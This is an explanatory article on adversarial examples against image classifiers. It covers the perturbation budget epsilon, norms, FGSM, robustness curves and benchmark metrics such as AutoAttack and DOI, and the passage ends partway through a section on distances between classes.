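# How perturbation size (epsilon) affects adversarial attacks on neural networks and the attacker's choice of error

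## Adversarial examples and what epsilon measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. Most research on the subject concerns neural networks that classify images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made hard-to-see changes to photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet labelled every altered picture printed in the paper "ostrich". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early attacks of this kind to 1988 and adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. It classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the inputs and not the trained model.

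Epsilon (ε) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an input under a stated measure of size. How large a change still counts as slight is a matter of convention. An epsilon value means little unless the measure and the scale are also given.

### Logits, margins and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a label. For an image, the features are brightness values, with one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel (red, green and blue) in colour. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs in ten classes, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

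The network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, from its input and predicts the class with the highest logit. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the logits alone determine the label. The margin of the predicted class over another class is the difference between their logits. The label stays the same as long as every margin is positive, so an attack works by making one of them negative.

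The attacker's main tool for this is the gradient of a score with respect to the input. It has one entry per feature, which gives the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases. Backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, computes all the entries at once.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define the attacker's task as follows. Let x be the original input, y its correct label, x′ the altered input and C(x′) the label the classifier gives it. The altered input must satisfy

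‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where the double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ y, whatever the wrong label turns out to be. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = y*, a label the attacker picked beforehand. The ostriches were targeted. *SDM* (2026), which presents a newer attack, still defines the untargeted case in the same way.

Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks weaker than targeted ones, since an attacker can produce an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. On a ten-class problem, an untargeted attacker can accept any of the nine wrong classes, while a targeted attacker needs a specific one.

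Attackers also differ in their access to the network. A white-box attacker knows its architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST concedes that white-box access is a very strong assumption, but justifies it as a test against the worst case. A success rate is hard to interpret without the attacker's access and goal, the pixel scale, and the limit on perturbation. *VoteAlign* (2026), a study of how to detect attacked images, states all of these. Its attacks on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, are white-box and untargeted, and they change no pixel value by more than 3/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

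Dong and colleagues calculate the attack success rate differently for untargeted and targeted attacks. For an untargeted attack, they divide the number of errors the attack causes by the number of inputs the network originally classified correctly. For a targeted attack, they divide by all inputs, including those the network already misclassified.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy, the defender's counterpart to attack success, as the share of inputs on which the classifier stays correct under every allowed perturbation. Checking every perturbation is computationally intractable in general, even for networks with one layer, so researchers run strong attacks and report the share of inputs the classifier still gets right. The published figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that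 the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack at an epsilon of 8/255. The attack therefore succeeds on 1 − 75.28/93.6, or about 20%, of the images the model classifies correctly when clean.

### The units of epsilon

Digital images usually store each brightness value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers tend to divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. An epsilon of 8/255, or about 0.0314, is normally measured in the l-infinity norm, so the attacker can raise or lower each red, green and blue value by up to 8 brightness levels. All 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by that much at once.

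A perturbation of 8/255 looks small to the eye. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares images attacked at this size with harmless edits, using LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference that is zero for identical images. The attacked images average 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for saving the image again as a near-lossless JPEG. A viewer can notice the perturbation on close inspection in a minority of the images.

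Not every paper uses the 0-to-1 scale. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, with epsilons from 2 to 32. Those are raw brightness levels, equivalent to roughly 0.008 to 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Many networks take rescaled inputs, and it is easy to miss that this changes what epsilon measures. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, Inkawhich (2018) attacks a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Before an image enters the network, 0.1307 is subtracted from each pixel value and the result is divided by 0.3081. Inkawhich's code converts the image back to the 0-to-1 scale before adding the perturbation. Skipping this step and adding 0.1 to the rescaled values would change the actual brightness by only about 0.03.

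### Why epsilons in different norms do not compare

The l-infinity norm takes the largest change to any feature and ignores the rest. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the root. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the l0 norm counts how many features changed at all. Engineers often use mean squared error (MSE) as well, which is the squared l2 length divided by the number of features d:

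MSE = (l2)² / d

Szegedy and colleagues reported the square root of this quantity. Their AlexNet examples averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 brightness levels.

How an l-infinity figure translates into an l2 figure depends on how the attacker spreads the change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) recalls the general rule, which is that the l2 length is at least the l-infinity size and at most √d times it. With 3,072 features √d is about 55.4, so the rule leaves a lot of room. Here are four changes to a 32 by 32 colour image:

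| Change to the image | l-infinity | l2 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.0314 | 1.739 | 0.00098 |
| Every value moves by 2/255 | 0.0078 | 0.435 | 0.00006 |
| l2 length of 0.5, spread evenly | 0.0090 (2.3/255) | 0.5 | 0.00008 |
| l2 length of 0.5, all on one value | 0.5 (127.5/255) | 0.5 | 0.00008 |

The last two rows have the same l2 length and the same MSE, and their l-infinity sizes differ by a factor of 55.

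*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) uses 1.739 because a proof that no l2 change up to that length alters the label also covers every l-infinity change up to 8/255. The figure is too large for a general conversion between the two norms, because an l2 budget of 1.739 also includes many changes that exceed the l-infinity limit.

One could instead match budgets by volume, which the 2015 analysis suggests as a fairer comparison. The set of all changes within a budget forms a ball around the image, and the l2 ball with the same volume as the l-infinity ball of 8/255 has a radius of about 0.84. But balls of equal volume can contain mostly different changes. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) proves that the overlap between two such balls shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. For CIFAR-10, less than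 a trillionth of the l-infinity ball lies inside its l2 counterpart. This is because moving each value by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 nearly always produces a change with an l2 length very close to 1.0, which is outside the radius of 0.84.

The attacks found in practice also differ by norm. In experiments on ordinary networks, *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) found that none of the l1 adversarial examples fell within the l-infinity budget tested, and none of the l-infinity examples fell within the l1 budget.

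RobustBench sets its CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. Bunzel calls the l2 budget a weaker threat, and the leaderboard averages are consistent with this, at 76.36% robust accuracy for the l2 models and 53.44% for the l-infinity models, although these are different sets of models. Even so, the l2 budget allows a single value to change by half the brightness range, which the l-infinity budget rules out. Epsilon values for different norms can be far apart. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts judged which perturbations they could not perceive, and by majority vote settled on 16/255 in l-infinity, 2 in l2 and 20 in l1.

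### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to spend an l-infinity budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Its formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, which training tries to minimize; it is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. θ is the network's parameters, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker computes this gradient once and keeps only the sign of each entry. The attacker then moves each feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss, leaving any feature with a zero gradient unchanged, and clips any value outside the valid brightness range. Moving every feature by ε makes sense because the l-infinity norm of the perturbation is the same as if only one feature had moved by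 ε.

Carlini and Wagner describe a targeted version that uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Iterative attacks take several smaller steps and usually find errors that a single step misses.

In the best-known demonstration, a perturbation with an epsilon of 0.007 makes GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. On that network's input scale, 0.007 is about one brightness level. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger epsilon of 0.25 and got a 99.9% error rate from a simple linear classifier. A maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An epsilon of 0.25 is about eight times 8/255, and the changes are plainly visible. They argue that this is acceptable because MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still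 read them easily.

FGSM takes little enough compute to run during training, which made adversarial training practical. In adversarial training, developers attack the training images as they go and train the network to label the attacked versions correctly. In the same study, this lowered the maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of ±ε to each pixel, which takes less compute, left it at 86.2%.

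Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in a general form:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ ranges over all changes within the budget. The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part the trainer's. FGSM is then a one-step attempt at the inner part. Epsilon enters the formula through the set of allowed δ, so whoever trains the network has to choose its value in advance.

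### Why many tiny changes add up

It may seem odd that a change of one brightness level per value can matter at all. A camera that stores 8 bits discards anything finer than 1/255, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a sensible classifier should likewise ignore differences below the precision of its data. Their explanation for why it does not starts from a linear model, where a class score is a weighted sum of the features. If w is the list of weights and the attacker adds a change η to the input, the score changes by

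w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

With each η limited to ε in size, the attacker gets the largest increase by matching every sign, so that each term contributes ε times the absolute weight. The total is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

or ε·m·n, if m is the average absolute weight. For a linear model the FGSM step is exactly this change, and no other change within the budget does better.

As the number of features n increases, the perturbation's l-infinity size stays at ε but its effect on the score grows. Suppose a model has 3,072 weights, each 0.01 in absolute value, and ε is 8/255. Changing one feature by ε shifts the score by only about 0.0003. Changing every feature by ε, with signs chosen so that all the shifts add up, moves the score by 0.96, enough to change many predictions. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by about 0.017, smaller by a factor of √n, because the individual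 shifts mostly cancel.

Neural networks are not linear, and it is disputed how well the argument applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues hold that common designs behave linearly enough for it to apply, and they take the success of FGSM as evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise on networks of the usual kind, which are piecewise linear. It found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces, and that there are more breaks between pieces along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Mądry and colleagues observed that as epsilon grows, the perturbations that raise the loss most align less and less with the gradient. These findings are strong evidence against treating a network as literally linear near an image. Small aligned changes can still add up, however, and FGSM does cause errors. The formula is probably best read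 as exact for linear models and as a first approximation for networks, one that gets worse as epsilon rises.

A toy classifier small enough to check by hand shows the exact case. It has four features, all far from their limits, so clipping never comes into play. There are three classes, and the logits at the input are:

| Class | Logit at the input | Weights on the four features |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
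| B | 1.5 | (4, −4, 1, −1) |
| C | 0 | (−5, 5, 5, −5) |

The prediction is A, with a margin of 0.5 over B. Softmax gives A a probability of 57%, B 35% and C 8%. Since A's weights are all zero, its logit stays at 2.0 however the attacker changes the input, so B's logit has to rise by 0.5 to match it.

Let t be the most that any feature may move. The attacker raises B's logit the most by raising the first and third features by t and lowering the second and fourth by t, which adds 4t + 4t + t + t = 10t. No other change of l-infinity size t adds more, because 10 is the sum of B's absolute weights. B ties with A when 10t = 0.5, so t = 0.05 and the change is (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05). A stays ahead of B under every smaller change. Class C starts further behind and needs a larger change.

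## How success changes as epsilon grows: the robustness curve

An attack on the toy input fails at every budget below 0.05 and brings B level with A at 0.05. If a tie counts as an error, 0.05 is the input's minimal perturbation, the smallest change that makes the network err on it. Other inputs have other minimal perturbations, and an input that the network already gets wrong has one of zero. The robustness curve collects these thresholds for a whole test set. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it as

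ρ(ε) = (number of test inputs with ‖δ*(x)‖ > ε) / (number of test inputs)

where δ*(x) is the minimal perturbation of input x. The value ρ(ε) is the robust accuracy at budget ε, and ρ(0) is the accuracy on clean inputs.

This ideal curve can never rise as epsilon grows. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make every change allowed at 4/255, so every input that was breakable at 4/255 stays breakable, and others may become breakable too.

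*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) named the curve but plotted it as an error rate that rises with epsilon, rather than an accuracy that falls. Definitions of the attack success rate also differ. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines it as 1 − ρ(ε), which counts the network's clean errors as successes, whereas Dong and colleagues exclude these errors for untargeted attacks. If a model has 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, an untargeted attack's success rate is 50% by the first definition and 44% by the second.

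A measured curve, like any measured robust accuracy, is only an upper bound. If an attack finds an error at distance d(x), the true minimal perturbation is d(x) or less, so counting the inputs with d(x) > ε gives a curve on or above the ideal one. Like the ideal curve, a curve built this way from one distance per input cannot rise as ε grows. Curves measured by running a separate attack at each ε sometimes do.

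In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat a drop in success rate at larger budgets as a sign of a flawed attack. They also advise increasing epsilon until the attack succeeds on every input. An l-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guess at that budget. If accuracy is still high there, the attack isn't working.

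### Ten inputs and two models

Here are invented minimal perturbations for two models, P and Q, on the same ten images, in l-infinity brightness levels (so 9 means 9/255):

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Model Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 22 |

To read off robust accuracy at a budget, count the entries above it. At 4/255, P has eight such entries and Q has five.

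| Budget | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 80% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 40% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 40% |

Whether P or Q is more robust depends on how large a change the attacker can make. P is more robust at 4/255 and at the usual benchmark budget of 8/255. The curves meet at 9/255, where both models are at 40%. From 10/255, Q is more robust until the attack succeeds on its last remaining image at 22/255.

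### Crossings between real networks

In an early case for robustness curves, Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models, half for CIFAR-10 and half for ImageNet, and plotted accuracy against epsilon and against the number of iterations or queries the attack used. Two of the CIFAR-10 models were adversarially trained at 8/255, one by the method of Mądry and colleagues and one by TRADES, a later variant. Against an iterated version of FGSM at 8/255, the TRADES model kept 56.8% accuracy and the Mądry model 48.3%. The TRADES model also had the larger median minimal perturbation, 0.037 against 0.030. But neither summary figure shows that the two models' curves cross under white-box attacks, with the TRADES model ahead at an epsilon of 0.05 and behind at 0.15. Dong and colleagues "strongly advise" researchers to make curves their main way of reporting results.

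This crossing may not matter much. An epsilon of 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the value used in training, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognizable.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found crossings at more ordinary budgets. They compared small CIFAR-10 networks from five training methods. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their results are:

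| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at an epsilon of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255, where it beats only the undefended network. Each of these epsilons would be an ordinary choice for a paper to report.

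Testing a few more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second at every budget on the other. So in principle, the order at the tested budgets doesn't determine the order in between. The construction is artificial, with points placed along a line, and real curves are unlikely to cross so often. Even so, of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues counted at three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget.

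A curve can also show that a model has fitted its training budget too closely. Risse and colleagues saw the slope change at about 0.1 for two networks trained at an epsilon of 0.1, on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. One possible explanation is that training had pushed the point of failure only just past the budget. Such a model would look robust if it were tested only at 0.1.

The robustness curve also depends on the norm. For a linear classifier with two classes, Göpfert and colleagues show that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the epsilon axis. When the boundary between the classes is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. In one of their examples, every point lies at an l2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the l2 curve drops from 100% to zero in one step, while the l1 and l-infinity curves drop in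 several steps.

### How a weak attack distorts the curve

Because a measured curve is only an upper bound, a high one can mean either a robust model or a poor attack. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure the second possibility. For each input they take the smallest successful change that any of their attacks found, and treat the resulting curve as the best available estimate of the ideal one. They then score each attack by how close its own curve comes. Scionis and colleagues, who use the same score, call it the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), and call the area under an attack's curve the AUREC:

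AUREC(a) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_min

AOI(a) = [ρ(0)·ε_min − AUREC(a)] / [ρ(0)·ε_min − AUREC(a*)]

Here a is the attack under test, a* is the combination of all attacks, and ε_min is the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. The product ρ(0)·ε_min is the area under the flat curve of an attack that never finds an adversarial example. An attack scores 1 if it matches the combination on every input and 0 if it finds no adversarial examples within the range.

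Each image adds a strip to the area under model P's curve, one tenth high and as wide as the image's minimal perturbation, so the total area is the average minimal perturbation, 7.4 brightness levels. The flat curve has an area of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Suppose a weaker attack finds the error on image 2 only at 12 instead of 2, but finds the minimal perturbation for every other image. The area under its curve is 8.4, so its AOI is (10.8 − 8.4) / (10.8 − 7.4), or about 71%. With this attack, P appears to have 70% robust accuracy at 8/255, when the true figure is 60%.

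Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each one 2,000 passes through the network per image. Results for the same attack often varied widely between implementations. APGD, a strong attack that adjusts its own step size, averaged 90.9% optimality on CIFAR-10 in the l1 norm with its original code, but 26% with the version in the ART software library. The ART version restarts from five random points by default and uses up its passes before trying smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the original code averaged only 36.2% in l2 and 39.1% in l-infinity, while another library's version, which uses a different loss function, averaged 95.9% and 97%.

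An attack's success rate at an unlimited budget doesn't show how small a change it can find. FGSM eventually fooled the CIFAR-10 models on 97.6% of images, but its optimality in l-infinity was only 62.9%, because it often needed a much larger change than necessary. No attack reached 100% optimality on average, so even the best one leaves the curve somewhat too high. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that people deploy a model that withstood a weak attack, and a better attack then fools it easily. They add that raw areas under the curve can't be compared fairly across models with different clean accuracy, because a curve that starts higher has more area to lose.

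### The case against a single epsilon

RobustBench ranks models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at one epsilon per norm and dataset. Scionis and colleagues argue for replacing this procedure with whole robustness curves, because curves cross or fall at different rates and a ranking at one epsilon may not hold at another. They also point out that a model that resists one norm may be weak in another, while RobustBench covers only l2 and l-infinity. They add that AutoAttack can't measure how far its result is from the worst case, and that its design fixes the amount of computation, so users can't reduce it for a rough answer or increase it for a tighter one.

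To replace it, they combined attacks that look for the smallest successful change. A greedy procedure gave each batch of queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to the attack that raised the average AOI most per query. They produced combinations for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, using 17 robust models to design them and 13 others, also robust, to check them. Of the 30 models, 20 are for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. The tests covered the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms with 1,000 images each.

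At 12,000 queries, the combinations match or beat AutoAttack's AOI on all 13 check models in l1, on 12 in l2 and on 10 in l-infinity. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the combinations draw on the same pool of attacks that defines the best-known curve. Also, AutoAttack returns no distances, so its curve was pieced together from runs at ten budgets. On plain robust accuracy at the benchmark budgets, the combinations beat AutoAttack by 1.5 points on average in l2. In l-infinity, the norm most papers use, they match or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models and are 0.2 points worse on average. So the evidence that AutoAttack misses many errors is fairly good for l2 and weak for l-infinity.

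To rank the models themselves, Scionis and colleagues introduce the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image they take the largest minimal perturbation that any model in the pool achieves, and call the resulting curve the defence frontier. Then

DOI(f) = AUREC(f) / AUREC(frontier)

where f is a model and both areas run up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. In the ten-image example, the frontier takes the larger entry in each column and averages 9.9 brightness levels. P averages 7.4 and Q 8.3, so P's DOI is 75% and Q's is 84%. Q wins, although P has the higher robust accuracy at 8/255.

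The integral runs until every model's curve has reached zero, so each area equals that model's average minimal perturbation, and ranking models by DOI is the same as ranking them by this average. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended the mean or median distance as the most useful single number for attacks without a budget. The mean and median can rank models differently. P has a median of 9 and Q has a median of 5.5, so P ranks higher by the median.

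The premise about norms gets the clearest support. Here are the DOI ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, with the labels that Scionis and colleagues use:

| Model | Norm used in training | Rank in l0 | Rank in l1 | Rank in l2 | Rank in l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | l-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | l1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | l1, l2 and l-infinity | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | l2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
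| C16 | l0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The best model in l-infinity ranks in the bottom half in every other norm. These gaps are too large for attack quality or a handful of images to explain.

### How unstable the rankings are

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets per norm. Across the l2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Across the l-infinity budgets, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places. In one substantial l2 crossing, C19 has 70.3% robust accuracy at the benchmark budget of 0.5 and C9 has 58.9%, but C9 overtakes C19 at larger budgets and ends up with a slightly higher DOI, 60.4% against 59.5%.

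The l-infinity result is harder to interpret. The same paper mentions only one l-infinity crossing beyond the benchmark budget of 4/255, between the ImageNet models I1 and I3. Leaving ties aside, each crossing moves two models by one place, so moving ten models two places each requires at least ten crossings. If only one lies beyond the budget, at least nine lie below it, where clean accuracy has more influence on the order. The finding would then mean that the benchmark order is unreliable for attackers weaker than the benchmark assumes but mostly reliable for stronger ones.

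The paper's DOI scores suggest more crossings than that remark implies. I3 has the highest robust accuracy at 4/255, with 54.1%, but only the fourth-highest DOI. I4 is nearly three points behind it at 4/255 but has a larger area overall, so I4 must be ahead at some other budget. C6 must likewise be ahead of C4 and C19 at other budgets, because it has the highest l-infinity DOI on CIFAR-10 even though both beat it by about a point at 8/255. These scores don't show whether the crossings lie above or below the benchmark budget. It seems unlikely that they all lie below it, because I4 would then have to gain its whole advantage in area before 4/255 and never lead again.

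Counting places is also a poor measure of how much robustness changed. C4 and C19 differ by 0.1 percentage points at 8/255, which is one image in 1,000. When models are this close, a tiny shift in their curves can reorder them without mattering to a user. The l2 case of C9 and C19 is better evidence for the argument than the number of models that moved.

### In defence of a single budget

Testing at a single budget ties the result to a specific claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a stated threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and limits, because otherwise nobody can prove its robustness claim false. If a developer claims robustness to l2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change may be worth knowing about but doesn't refute the claim. Croce and colleagues likewise test models against the type of threat the models were trained to resist,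 and criticize an earlier benchmark for failing to do so. A shared budget also lets researchers compare a new result directly with dozens of published ones.

The argument about computation is less clear-cut. AutoAttack runs each of its attacks only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so it finishes quickly on weak models. In l-infinity it used between 192 and 6,691 queries on the 13 check models, so for the strongest models, one AutoAttack figure takes more queries than a whole curve from the 4,000-query combination. But Risse and colleagues listed the computation needed for curves as a limitation in 2020, and Scionis and colleagues still have to run every attack on their reference models beforehand, which the query budgets exclude.

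A curve computed with few queries can sometimes settle a comparison early. C9's l-infinity curve after 4,000 queries already lies entirely below C6's after 12,000, and more queries can only lower it, so Scionis and colleagues would reject C9 then. This is reasonable in practice but doesn't prove that C6 is more robust, because C6's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack could lower it.

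One problem with the DOI, an area score, is that it depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose we add a third model that withstands changes of up to 40/255 on image 10 but does no better than P and Q on the other images. The frontier's average rises from 9.9 to 11.7, so P's DOI falls from 75% to 63% and Q's from 84% to 71%, although neither model has changed. Their order stays the same because both scores are divided by the same number. Scionis and colleagues deal with this problem by publishing a fixed reference pool.

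The choice of range matters more, because it can reverse the ranking. If the integral stops at 12/255, P's area is still 7.4 but Q's is only 6.3, so P ranks higher. Q's advantage over the full range comes entirely from budgets above 12/255. The DOI, which Scionis and colleagues call independent of epsilon, also reflects a choice about which epsilons matter, because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the attack succeeds on the last image. They acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model resists small changes or large ones, and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose. Their attacks are also all white-box and gradient-based, so their results can overstate the robustness of a model whose gradients mislead the attacker.

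Carlini and colleagues ask for both a stated budget and a curve that runs well past it. A curve with the claimed budget marked on it contains everything that a leaderboard figure does, provided the attack is equally strong, but it can't show whether that budget is sensible. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that RobustBench's budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that AutoAttack produces at that size. For a system that runs such a detector, the part of the curve below 8/255 would matter most.

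## How a value of epsilon is chosen and what it is meant to guarantee

The usual argument for testing at a small epsilon is that a change within epsilon is too small for a person to notice, so the image's correct label stays the same. If the network now gives a different answer, that answer must be an error. Benchmarks rely on this argument because they compare the network's new answer with the original image's label, without anyone relabeling the attacked image. Adversarial training also relies on it, because it trains the network to give the original label for every change within epsilon. If epsilon is too large, both the scoring and the training use the wrong label for some attacked images.

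### Where the standard budgets came from

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the l-infinity norm by the limited precision of digital images. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since what people notice also depends on how many pixels change. The precision argument supports only values of epsilon below 1/255, so it can't justify 8/255 or the 0.3 that became standard on MNIST, which is more than 76 brightness levels.

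Those two budgets became standard through the 2017 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, who trained networks at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, called the l-infinity ball a natural choice, and left richer notions of similarity to future research. Perceptual similarity is a reason to keep the budget small, but it would justify 6/255 or 10/255 just as well as 8/255. The other common budgets are 0.5 in l2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity and 3.0 in l2 on ImageNet. Mądry's laboratory released trained models at these values in 2019, and the values probably became standard as much through convenience as through any measurement. Scionis and colleagues call the benchmark epsilon arbitrary, and model rankings change when a different epsilon is used.

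Few papers have defended their choice of norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks by pixel norms. About half of the 27 used these norms because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

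Some researchers choose the budget partly by eye. Cao, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps*, attacked image-recognition models inside ten Android apps. On one app they ran seven attacks at budgets from 4/255 to 20/255, and the most successful attack's success rate rose from 34% to 71%. They recommended a budget between 8/255 and 16/255, because success fell off quickly below that range and they judged from sample images that changes of 16/255 and above are visible.

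### Whether people can see the change

Sen and colleagues also tested the norms on people. They showed participants pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and had them increase a change to each picture one brightness level at a time until they could just see a difference. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. If a pixel norm matched perception, each picture would have a single threshold in that norm for noticing a change, whatever the change's pattern.

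One comparison tests every such norm at once. The lp norm of a change v is

(|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |v_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

If a pattern changes s values by the same amount a, its lp norm is a · s^(1/p). Two patterns with the same s and a therefore have the same norm for every p, and if an lp norm matched what people notice, people would notice both patterns at the same a. Sen and colleagues tested this by changing 288 red values in the cat picture. The median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. No lp norm therefore matches what people notice, although p = 3 came closest among the measures tested.

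Another problem with the l-infinity norm is that it ignores how much of the picture changes. The median shift that people noticed was 35 levels in a patch of 8 by 12 pixels, but only 12 levels in a patch of 101 by 101 pixels. Both thresholds are above 8/255, so the experiment is better evidence against using one number for all kinds of change than against the standard values. The participants could also go back to the original picture at any time, so someone who sees only the attacked image would probably notice less.

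A norm bound can also exclude changes that hardly matter to people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, point to slightly shifted and rotated pictures of a dog and a horse that fool networks. These pictures look much like the originals to a person but differ from them by at least 0.87 in l-infinity. Robustness at 8/255 does not cover such changes.

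On MNIST, the perturbations are visible, so researchers settle for keeping the digits readable. Epsilon therefore only has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same, whether or not the change is visible.

### How far apart the classes are

One way to check this is to measure how close images of different classes are to each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in the l-infinity norm for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label.

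| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Budget they compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

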